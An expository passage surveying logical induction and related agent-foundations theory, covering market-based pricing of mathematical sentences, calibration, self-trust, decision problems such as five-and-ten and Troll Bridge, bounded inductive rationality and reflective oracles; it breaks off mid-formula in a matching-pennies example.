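A trader can also be useful while using very little information, whereas each hypothesis in Solomonoff's method predicts the whole stream of data. For example, a trader might use only the rule that the prices of φ and "not φ" should add up to $1. When they add up to 90 cents, it buys both and makes 10 cents, whatever φ means. Garrabrant and colleagues credit much of logical induction's success to this, because the market can combine many such rules into prices consistent with all of them, without any single trader having to hold a complete and correct hypothesis, as realizability would require.

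### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program on input n. Suppose the proof of φₙ becomes available on day 10n.

Consider a trader that deals only in the current day's sentence and never holds a share in more than one unproved sentence. It buys one share if the price is 80 cents or less, none if the price is 90 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. If the market starts by underpricing the pattern and then corrects itself, the trades might go like this:

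| Day | Price of the day's sentence | Shares bought | Day the proof arrives | Profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 cents | 1 | 10 | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| 10 | 70 cents | 1 | 100 | 30 cents | 70 cents |
| 100 | 85 cents | 0.5 | 1,000 | 7.5 cents | 77.5 cents |
| 1,000 | 92 cents | 0 | – | – | 77.5 cents |

The trader's plausible worth never falls below −60 cents. If the price had stayed at 60 cents, the trader would have made 40 cents on every round, exploiting the market. So in a logical inductor, the price of the day's sentence can be 80 cents or less on only finitely many days. A similar trader that buys up to 98 cents rules out a lasting price of 97 cents, and the same argument works for every price below $1.

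This is the idea behind the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)=1.$$

The length of the proofs makes no difference. If the proof of φₙ arrived on day $10^n$ instead of day 10n, the price of φₙ on day n would still approach 1 as n grows, and the market would get further and further ahead of the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices of an efficiently listed sequence of refutable sentences likewise approach 0.

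Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between sentences. Even if nobody can tell which of its three outputs the program will produce on input n, the day-n prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" come to add up to $1. If they added up to only 90 cents, a trader could buy all three and be sure of receiving $1. An agent can therefore have consistent expectations about another program's behaviour long before it can run that program.

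### What the prices settle on

The price of every sentence converges to a limit, written $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)$. If a price kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time.

The limits obey the laws of probability, although no limited reasoner can obey them from the start. Theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and if φ and ψ can't both be true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by describing, for each way of breaking these laws, a trader that would exploit it.

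The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. It can't sink to 0 because a trader could then exploit the market by buying one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares. Since no proof ever refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible labelling under which all the shares pay.

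The consistency of Peano arithmetic is such a sentence, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic never becomes certain of it. But let $f$ be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day $n$, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that no proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols reaches a contradiction, and this probability approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The same is true of stronger consistent theories, such as standard set theory.

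The limiting prices can also predict ordinary data. If the language contains symbols that the axioms don't constrain, those symbols can represent observations. The limiting prices then give every sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

### Calibration

Some facts have no pattern that an efficient program could find. The sentence "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7" is easy to write down, but Ackermann's function, Ack(n, n), grows so fast that nobody could compute that digit for even modest n. Suppose no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out cases in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the day-n price of the sentence approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader that kept buying would make about 2 cents a share on average.

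More generally, Garrabrant and colleagues show that about 80% of the sentences priced at around 80 cents turn out to be true, provided this percentage converges. It might not converge if, for example, the first sentence in a sequence depends on one unpredictable digit of π, the next 10 all depend on another, the next 100 on another, the next 1,000 on another, and so on. The sentences within each block are all true or all false, so 50 cents is a sensible price for each. But if the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the 1,111 sentences so far are true, and the market looks badly calibrated. After a much larger false block, it looks badly calibrated in the other direction. The theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning to near zero.

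The guarantee is stronger when an efficient program can find out how each prediction turned out before the next one is due. The average error then converges to zero, even on a subset of cases that an efficient rule selects using the market's own prices. This is more informative than calibration alone, since a forecaster can improve its calibration by cheating, for example by giving 80% to statements it knows are true in order to make up for mistakes elsewhere.

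### A sentence about its own price

A computable market is itself a program, so if the underlying theory can describe programs, some of the sentences on the market are about the market's own prices. The market's probabilities for these sentences are guaranteed to become accurate unless the price in question is extremely close to a boundary of the range the sentence describes. For example, the market's probability that the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents approaches 1 if the price is well inside that range and 0 if it is well outside.

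This gap at the boundary is what keeps self-reference from causing a contradiction. The diagonal lemma provides, for each day $n$, a sentence $\chi_n$ that amounts to "my price on day $n$ is below 1/2":

$$\chi_n \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)<\tfrac12$$

If the day's price is 45 cents, the sentence is true, and whoever buys a share makes 55 cents. If the price is 55 cents, the sentence is false, and whoever sells a share keeps 55 cents. Anyone can check the result later by computing the price. So if the price were 45 cents or less on infinitely many days, or 55 cents or more, an efficient trader could exploit the market. The same argument applies to any fixed distance from 50 cents, and so

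$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)=\tfrac12.$$

A trader with a continuous strategy can't exploit this sentence. It is false at exactly 50 cents and true at 49.999 cents, so to profit, the trader would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, which a continuous strategy can't do. If the market allowed such jumps, no price would balance the traders' orders, just as no definite map was accurate when the road crew always built the other route. The result depends on denying traders perfectly precise knowledge of the price. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that limited reasoners in general could avoid the classic paradoxes this way.

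If the sentence instead refers to a price of 80 cents, its price approaches 80 cents and, as far as any efficient trader can detect, is just below 80 cents about 80% of the time. In either case, each sentence is either true or false, and its price moves to $0 or $1 after day n, once the deductive process has proved or disproved it.

### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to its own future prices. Its current price for a sentence comes to match the expected value of its later price, so on average it predicts neither a rise nor a fall. For example, if it considers prices of 90 cents and 30 cents equally likely tomorrow, today's price should be about 60 cents.

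The self-trust theorem goes further. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \,\big|\, \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p.$$

Even if a logical inductor currently assigns φ a low probability, its current probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from trusting its later self this generally.

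Taken literally, the rough version is false. Let φ be the sentence "my price on that later day will be below 1/2". If the later price is above 1/2, φ is certainly false, so its probability on that supposition should be 0 and not at least 1/2. The actual theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a weight $w_n$, which is 0 when the later price is $p_n$ or less and rises smoothly to 1 over a narrow band above it:

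$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\,w_n\big]\;\gtrsim\;p_n\,\mathbb{E}_n\big[w_n\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expected value on day $n$, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if false. The sign ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. With a smooth weight, the inductor can trust its later judgement in general and still recognise that it will be wrong about particular paradoxical sentences.

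The theorem is less informative when the later price is very unlikely to exceed $p_n$, because both sides are then close to zero and the permitted error may be larger than either. It also applies only to the inductor's own later prices, not to those of a successor with a different design.

### What the theorems do not promise

All these results concern the long run. If you take a logical inductor and set every price on day 23 to zero, or even every price on the first million days, the result is still a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day, and early prices can be absurd. On day 17, "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents while ψ alone costs 1 cent. Dividing the first price by the second to get the probability of φ given ψ would give 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1.

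It would help to know how long to wait, but no computable rule can say. Suppose there were a program that took any sentence φ and any margin, and returned a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. Then you could determine whether any sentence is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of φ. If you find one, φ is a theorem.
2. Meanwhile, for smaller and smaller margins, check the prices of φ after the day the program returns. If a price is further from $1 than the margin, φ is not a theorem.
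3. One of the searches must succeed. If φ has no proof, its limiting price is below $1, so for a small enough margin the price will eventually be too low.

But no program can determine which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that can describe programs, so no such rule exists for any logical inductor.

The amount of computation is also a problem. As written, the algorithm tests each candidate set of prices against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false, which for 100 sentences means $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, labellings. It also has no way to prioritize questions, so an agent that needs one answer by a deadline can't direct computation to that question. Choosing an action based on the prices raises other problems.

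Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's method, which nobody can run but which combines predictors in a way that many practical methods share. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten other properties that earlier writers had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning with limited time, but much weaker evidence about any system that has to act on its beliefs soon.

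### The limits of computable inductive logics

A later result shows that some of these limits don't come from the market construction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to sentences to model scientific reasoning. The logic's language should be rich enough for science, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

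One natural approach, which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed in 1982, fails badly on accessibility. Its Gaifman condition requires the probability of "every number has property F" to be the limit of the probabilities that 0 has it, that 0 and 1 both have it, and so on. Mercier and colleagues show that if a probability function meets this condition and gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1, it must give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, so it isn't even limit computable.

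Logical inductors avoid this by violating the Gaifman condition. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each sentence of the form "proof number n does not reach a contradiction" is a theorem, so its limiting price is 1, as is the limiting price of any finite conjunction of these sentences. The condition would then require "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to have probability 1 as well, but its limiting price in a logical inductor is lower. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this violation because they already knew that no computable method could converge to coherent beliefs that satisfy the condition.

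Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and require only that theorems have probability 1 and that probabilities add up for sentences that provably can't both be true. No computable function can meet even these requirements. If a program could compute such probabilities to any desired precision, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each sentence or its negation, choosing one that leaves a positive probability that everything accepted so far is true. Such a choice always exists, and the program can find it. Nothing with positive probability is refutable, so the accepted sentences would form a computable, consistent set that includes the theorems of Peano arithmetic and settles every question of arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no such set exists.

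Approximating the probabilities from below doesn't help, because a rising lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives a falling upper bound on the probability of φ. Together, the lower and upper bounds would make the function computable. Limit computability is the best possible, and Mercier and colleagues construct functions that achieve it.

They don't discuss logical induction, but their theorem applies to its limiting prices, which meet both requirements. Those prices are limit computable, because the daily prices are a computable sequence that converges to them, so they are as close to computable as the theorem allows. The daily prices are fully computable only because they don't meet both requirements. On any given day, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero, so almost all theorems have a price of zero.

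Mercier and colleagues consider limit computable probabilities "wholly unsatisfying". Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually have some guarantee of how fast an estimate improves as the sample grows. A limit computable function comes with no such guarantee, and the argument about theorems shows that no computable one exists for logical inductors. Provability induction addresses part of this complaint because it concerns the price of φₙ on day n and not only the eventual limit, but it too holds only from some unknown day onwards.

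Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a computable probability function that learns logic instead of knowing all of it in advance. For example, it might conclude B only once it has learned both A and "A implies B". A logical inductor's daily prices are already a worked-out example of this, although nobody can say in general how long the learning takes.

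## Making decisions with logical inductors

A logical inductor can price sentences about what an agent will do and what it will earn. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) credit Scott Garrabrant with pointing out in 2017 that the obvious way to use these prices, choosing the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it, fails. Garrabrant named two obstacles: an agent gets no feedback about actions it never takes, and nobody knows how to make it updateless about mathematical facts.

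### Actions the agent never takes

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem once a day. Each day it uses the inductor's current prices to compare the expected payoffs conditional on each action, taking the $5 if that payoff is higher and the $10 otherwise. With some logical inductors, the agent takes the $5 forever instead of learning to take the $10.

This can happen if one trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader's bets push the expected payoff of the $5 to $5 and that of the $10 to $0, so the agent takes the $5. The market cancels bets about the bill the agent doesn't take. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about the $5 were accurate and its bets about the $10 are void, and it can do the same the next day. Traders with more accurate estimates for the $10 can't profit from them, because their bets about it are void too. As with the spurious proof, the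 mistake can last because the agent acts on it, and the logical induction criterion doesn't prevent this because it only rules out unlimited profits.

### Forced exploration

Epsilon-exploration makes traders lose money on such mistakes. Suppose the agent takes any action that the inductor gives a probability below 1%. If the sentence "the agent takes the $10" costs less than 1 cent, the agent takes the $10 and everyone who bought the sentence profits. So while the agent still prefers the $5, the price settles near 1 cent, and the agent takes the $10 about once in 100 days, on days that no efficient trader can pick out in advance. On those days the wealthy trader's bets count, and it loses money. In the long run the agent takes the $10 about 99% of the time, for an average of about $9.95.

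One danger of exploration is that some actions are irreversible. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent will eventually press if it keeps exploring. If the agent has a 1% chance of pressing the button at each decision, it has a more than 99% chance of pressing it within 500 decisions.

*Musings on Exploration* adds that estimates conditional on rare events are unreliable, because conditioning on an event with probability p can multiply errors by 1/p, which is 100 for an action taken 1% of the time. The post favours exploring only when the agent expects the information to outweigh the losses from exploring and doesn't expect a trap. AIXI explores in this way, but with a bad prior it can believe that any departure from its routine leads to disaster, and so never find out otherwise. A commenter replied that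 an agent can learn from the exploration of simpler agents that it simulates, so few agents need to take the risk themselves. But under the usual exploration rule, an agent explores just as much after learning from others.

Exploration can also mislead the agent. Suppose it receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability that the inductor assigned to it taking the $5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. An agent that takes the $5 99% of the time usually gets $5 + $99 = $104. When it explores by taking the $10, the prediction is the same, so it gets $10 + $99 = $109 and learns that the $10 is better. As it switches to the $10, the predicted probability of the $5 falls to 1%, and its usual payoff falls to $11. The agent is always right that the $10 pays $5 more given the prediction, but exploration never shows it what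 happens when it predictably takes the $5. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it.

### Which state of knowledge should choose the policy?

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. Suppose an agent knows the result of a coin toss and a powerful predictor doesn't. The agent can take either $5 or $10. On heads, it also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 on tails. The best policy is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, worth ½ × $110 + ½ × $5 = $57.50 on average. But on tails the agent gains nothing from the prediction, and on heads it can't affect what it would have done on tails, so it takes the $10 both times and averages $10.

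Updateless decision theory solves this by using the agent's prior to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no comparable prior, because its early prices may be absurd and its later ones already reflect the facts the agent would need to ignore.

One attempt at updatelessness used universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that see no theorems. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why they don't help an agent imagine that a digit of π is different. A string that matches π for many digits and then differs is more complex than π itself, so a powerful universal inductor predicts the true digits without any axioms. Because of this failure, *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether full logical updatelessness is achievable.

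Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) traces the difficulty to a difference between observing and thinking. An agent that already knows all of logic and only gathers observations can choose a table of responses at the start for its later selves to follow without thinking. An agent that also learns logic becomes smarter over time, and its early self can't write down the right response to every future theorem. It therefore has to hand control to a more powerful reasoner that it doesn't understand, which is again the problem of trusting a successor.

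Demski proposed a compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. On day n, the agent uses the inductor's prices from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the day-n prices as input and outputs an action. For example, an agent might use prices from day 1,000 to choose how to act on prices from day 1,000,000.

Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is replaced by the parity of a digit of π. If the inductor can't yet predict the parity on day 1,000, the agent selects a policy of paying, as an updateless agent does with the coin. If the inductor can already predict the losing parity, the agent refuses. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that can out-compute the predictor can work out what is in the opaque box and then take both boxes, which the predictor learns to expect. The method helps here if the predictor can reproduce the early calculation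 that selects the policy, because the agent then does best to select one-boxing.

There is no principled way to choose f. A slower f lets the agent ignore more facts, but the agent then judges policies by cruder prices. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" that offers little insight. A commenter warned that an agent that ignores too much might give up control to imaginary beings, while one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate. The commenter suggested using human intuitions to decide what to ignore. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with each other.

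### Troll Bridge

Policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge, a problem due largely to Sam Eisenstat. Demski has analysed several versions of it. An agent can stay where it is and get $0, or cross a bridge and get $10. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses $10. In the first version, crossing for a bad reason means crossing when the agent's formal system is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs of what each action pays and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −$10".

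1. Suppose P has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. Staying provably pays $0, so the agent must also have found a proof that crossing pays at least that much.
3. The system can retrace the agent's computation and prove that it crosses. It therefore proves two different payoffs for the same event, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −$10.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The system can go through this argument itself, and by Löb's theorem it proves P.
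6. The agent finds the proof and stays where it is.

Staying is understandable here, since the agent can't prove that its system is consistent. But its reasoning is strange, because it treats crossing as something that would make arithmetic inconsistent.

An agent that uses probabilities can still refuse to cross the bridge. Suppose the agent is certain of whatever it can prove and plays chicken, crossing whenever it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge in exactly that case. If the agent had a proof that crossing pays −$10, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, so crossing would pay −$10. By Löb's theorem, it has such a proof. The agent is therefore certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, and it would refuse to cross even if an explosion cost it a millionth of a dollar. If it instead thought the bridge had a 1% chance of exploding, crossing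 would be worth 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $10 = $9.80.

An agent that uses a logical inductor and forced exploration may cross safely for a long time, earning $10 per crossing, and then stop when it discovers the proof. The table compares the main methods, with the troll's trigger adapted to each method.

| Method | Does the agent cross? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proven payoff | No | It proves that crossing pays −$10 |
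| Conditional probabilities with the chicken rule | No | The same argument makes it certain of −$10 |
| Logical inductor with forced exploration | Only at first | It eventually finds the proof |
| Policy selection | Only at first | The early prices eventually reflect the proof too |
| Trial and error without logic | Depends on its starting beliefs | The troll punishes only exploration |
| Counterfactuals not bound by proofs | It can | A proof about crossing needn't change the payoff it expects |

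The result for policy selection rests on a proof sketch. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an abstract version of the problem as a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs could determine what would have followed from an action not taken.

*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge unfair because agents learn cause and effect by experimenting, and a troll that punishes experiments could defeat almost any learner, including a person who crosses out of curiosity. This is a good objection to the versions that punish exploration. It is weaker against the proof-based version, which contains no experiments, and it doesn't explain why an agent with a long record of safe crossings should suddenly stop. Demski accepts that the problem can be unfair to a learner without logic. However, such a learner can still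 cross if it starts out optimistic, whereas the agent in the real Troll Bridge refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

Counterfactuals that ignore proofs avoid this problem, but Demski argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book. He proposes making the two match in real situations while letting them differ in hypothetical ones. When the agent supposes that it has proved crossing to be bad, its conditional expectation drops but its counterfactual one stays at $10. It would therefore cross even under that supposition, for a good reason, and the bridge would hold. The Löbian argument then fails, so the agent never finds such a proof and the two expectations agree. Demski had not constructed a theory with these properties.

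### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid counterfactual payoffs. Their boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) faces a series of decisions. In round $t$ it chooses one of finitely many options, estimates the reward as $e_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Options it doesn't choose have no defined reward.

A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward $h_t$. An agent is a BRIA for a set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

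$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\ \le\ 0$$

It must also have good grounds for rejecting hypotheses. It rejects a hypothesis whenever $h_t>e_t$, meaning that the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects. If this happens infinitely often, there must be a set $M$ of test rounds, in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended, whose record

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

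goes to minus infinity over the rounds $T$ in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A single test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than it expects.

In the five-and-ten problem, let taking the $5 give a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends the $10 and promises 1. Every test yields exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always 1. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, its reward must average 1, which requires taking the $10 in almost every round. The wealthy trader's trick doesn't work here, because an agent can't dismiss a promise without testing it.

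The same argument proves that if an efficient program can identify an option guaranteed to give a reward of at least $L_t$ in each round, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of $L_t$. It follows that BRIAs learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. They also learn to value unpredictable options at their average reward. For example, when offered a choice between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π, a BRIA learns to take the 0.6 if it can't predict the digits better than chance.

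The main existence theorem shows that a BRIA can be computable. In each round, the hypotheses compete in an auction, each bidding the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and earns 0.4 loses 0.5, so one that repeatedly earns less than it promises runs out of money.

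Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as $1/(n\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects gets further tests. But the allowances for all hypotheses total only about 24 over the first million rounds, which limits the agent's average overestimate to about 0.000024 per round.

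The auction unavoidably needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If a BRIA were as easy to compute as its hypotheses, one of them could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

Promises are necessary because the agent may test policies at different times. Suppose it can choose any number on a list and receives that number as its reward. It tests "take the largest" on the list 0.2, 0.4 and "take the smallest above 0.5" on the list 0.6, 0.9. The worse policy earns more, 0.6 compared with 0.4. If "take the largest" promises exactly what it will get, it earns what it promised whenever the agent tests it. Random testing would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

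They also reject regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned, as the standard for a rational agent. In one version of Newcomb's problem, minimising regret also minimises reward. An agent certain to choose the first option earns 0.75, but the second would have paid 1, so its regret is 0.25. An agent certain to choose the second earns only 0.25, but has no regret because the first would have paid the same.

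### Games between such agents

Two BRIAs that repeatedly play the same game each earn, in the long run, at least what they could guarantee themselves with a fixed move. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, there are BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to it.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of FairBot, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and a player can guarantee 1 by defecting. Suppose both agents estimate 1.5 and cooperate in most rounds. In occasional test rounds, one player tries a move while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect and get 3" then earns only 1 per test, so its record falls by 2 each time and the agent may go on rejecting it. (Dividing all payoffs by 3 keeps them between 0 and 1.)

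Each agent maximises only its current reward, so unlike players in the usual theory of repeated games, it doesn't cooperate out of fear of later punishment. But the construction needs the two agents to coordinate when they test, and the theorem shows only that cooperative BRIAs exist. If both agents defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, their average reward is 1.01, so other BRIAs can settle near that. Levine describes separate work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on changing agents' options and incentives, without predicting how the agents will play, so that none of the people they act for does worse.

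### What the criterion gives up

The criterion guarantees nothing about any single decision. An agent can make a million bad choices at the start and still satisfy it, and the theory provides no way to decide what odds to accept on one unproved conjecture. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give such advice in general. The criterion also allows agents to stay pessimistic, as the cooperating agents above do when they expect 1.5 but earn nearly 2.

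Ignoring the future is more dangerous. If a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for pressing Demski's button, an agent that expects less has to test it. Testing only hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects is more selective than exploring at random, but it doesn't protect the agent when acting on such a promise causes an irreversible disaster. BRIAs also needn't have consistent probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could require them.

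No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to build directly on the criterion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes a related approach, in which agents update on their own actions as evidence about the universe they are in. This lets them cooperate in ways that causal decision theory rules out. The approach also fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions.

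## Reflective oracles

A logical inductor uses more computing time than the traders it learns from, and a BRIA uses slightly more than its hypotheses, so neither learns from anything as powerful as itself. This is a problem for an agent whose world contains equally powerful agents. Reflective oracles solve this problem. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, including some that no program could answer alone. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

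### A machine that does the opposite

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea with a version of the liar paradox. A machine T obtains its own code by quining and queries an oracle on whether T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

If the oracle always answers yes, T always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, T always outputs 1. Both answers are wrong, so no oracle with a fixed answer can be right about T, however powerful it is.

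Suppose instead that the oracle tosses a fair coin each time and answers yes on heads. T then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, the one case in which a reflective oracle may give either answer. No other probability of answering yes works. For example, if the oracle answered yes with probability 0.4, T would output 1 with probability 0.6, and the correct answer would always be yes. If T's query used a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.2, so that T output 1 with probability 0.8.

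### The definition

A query has three parts: a machine $T$ that can toss coins and consult the oracle $O$, a history $x$ that $T$ takes as input, and a threshold $p$, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. Write $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ when it runs with $O$, and $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call $O$ reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

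$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\lambda_T^O(0\mid x)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0$$

If $T$ is certain to output 0 or 1, the second condition applies when its probability of outputting 1 is below $p$. The oracle must therefore answer yes if that probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random, independently on each call.

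Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever without an output. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but the definition does not fix its answers in between. A stricter version, which Fallenstein and her co-authors used first, requires a single cutoff between 0.3 and 0.5 inclusive, with yes below it and no above it. If the cutoff is 0.4, the oracle in effect treats the machine as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This is called completing the machine, and it gives any machine a proper probability distribution over outputs.

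A program can find the cutoff by repeated halving. It asks about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the cutoff to an interval of width 1/1,024, and the program never has to run the machine it is asking about.

### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle has to be right about infinitely many machines at once, and each of its answers can change what those machines do. To show that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues consider two infinite lists of numbers. One gives, for each query, the chance that the oracle says yes. The other gives, for each machine at each stage of its computation, the chance that it will end by outputting 1. The lists have to satisfy these rules:

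1. If a machine's next step is an ordinary one, its chance equals that of the stage it moves to.
2. If it tosses a coin, its chance is the average over the two stages that could follow. If it consults the oracle, the average uses the oracle's chance of saying yes.
3. If it stops, its chance is 1 if it has output 1 and 0 if it has output 0.
4. The oracle's chance of saying yes is 1 if the machine's chance is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

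Given any pair of lists, the rules determine which new pairs are acceptable. A reflective oracle corresponds to a fixed point, meaning a pair that is acceptable given itself. In the road crew example, Kakutani's theorem guaranteed an accurate map when the crew could toss a coin at exactly 1/2. Ky Fan's extension of that theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees a fixed point here, and Rule 4 allows the freedom at the jump that the theorem requires.

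This proof gives no way to find the oracle. Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle of level $k$ answers only the first $k$ queries in some fixed numbering, and it rounds each probability to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The search runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps and rejects the partial oracle if its answers break the definition. Otherwise it looks for an acceptable extension to level $k+1$, and if there is none, it backtracks and tries another partial oracle. The search never runs out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions always pass the test. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search returns to it only finitely many times, and the answers converge.

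Some reflective oracles are therefore limit computable, but none is computable. If a program could calculate the oracle's probabilities to within 1/3, a machine could use that program to compute the oracle's answer about the machine itself and then output the opposite. The machine's output would be fixed, so the oracle's answer would have to be fixed too, and it would be wrong. So there is no computable bound on how long the search takes to settle. The same argument shows that a program can't use a reflective oracle to decide which machines halt, since a program that could decide this could also calculate a limit computable oracle's answers.

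### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, no outcome would be consistent, because whoever was about to lose would switch. The economist Ken Binmore wrote in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

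Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a reflective oracle. A player constructs a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{heads})-u(\text{tails})+1}{2},$$

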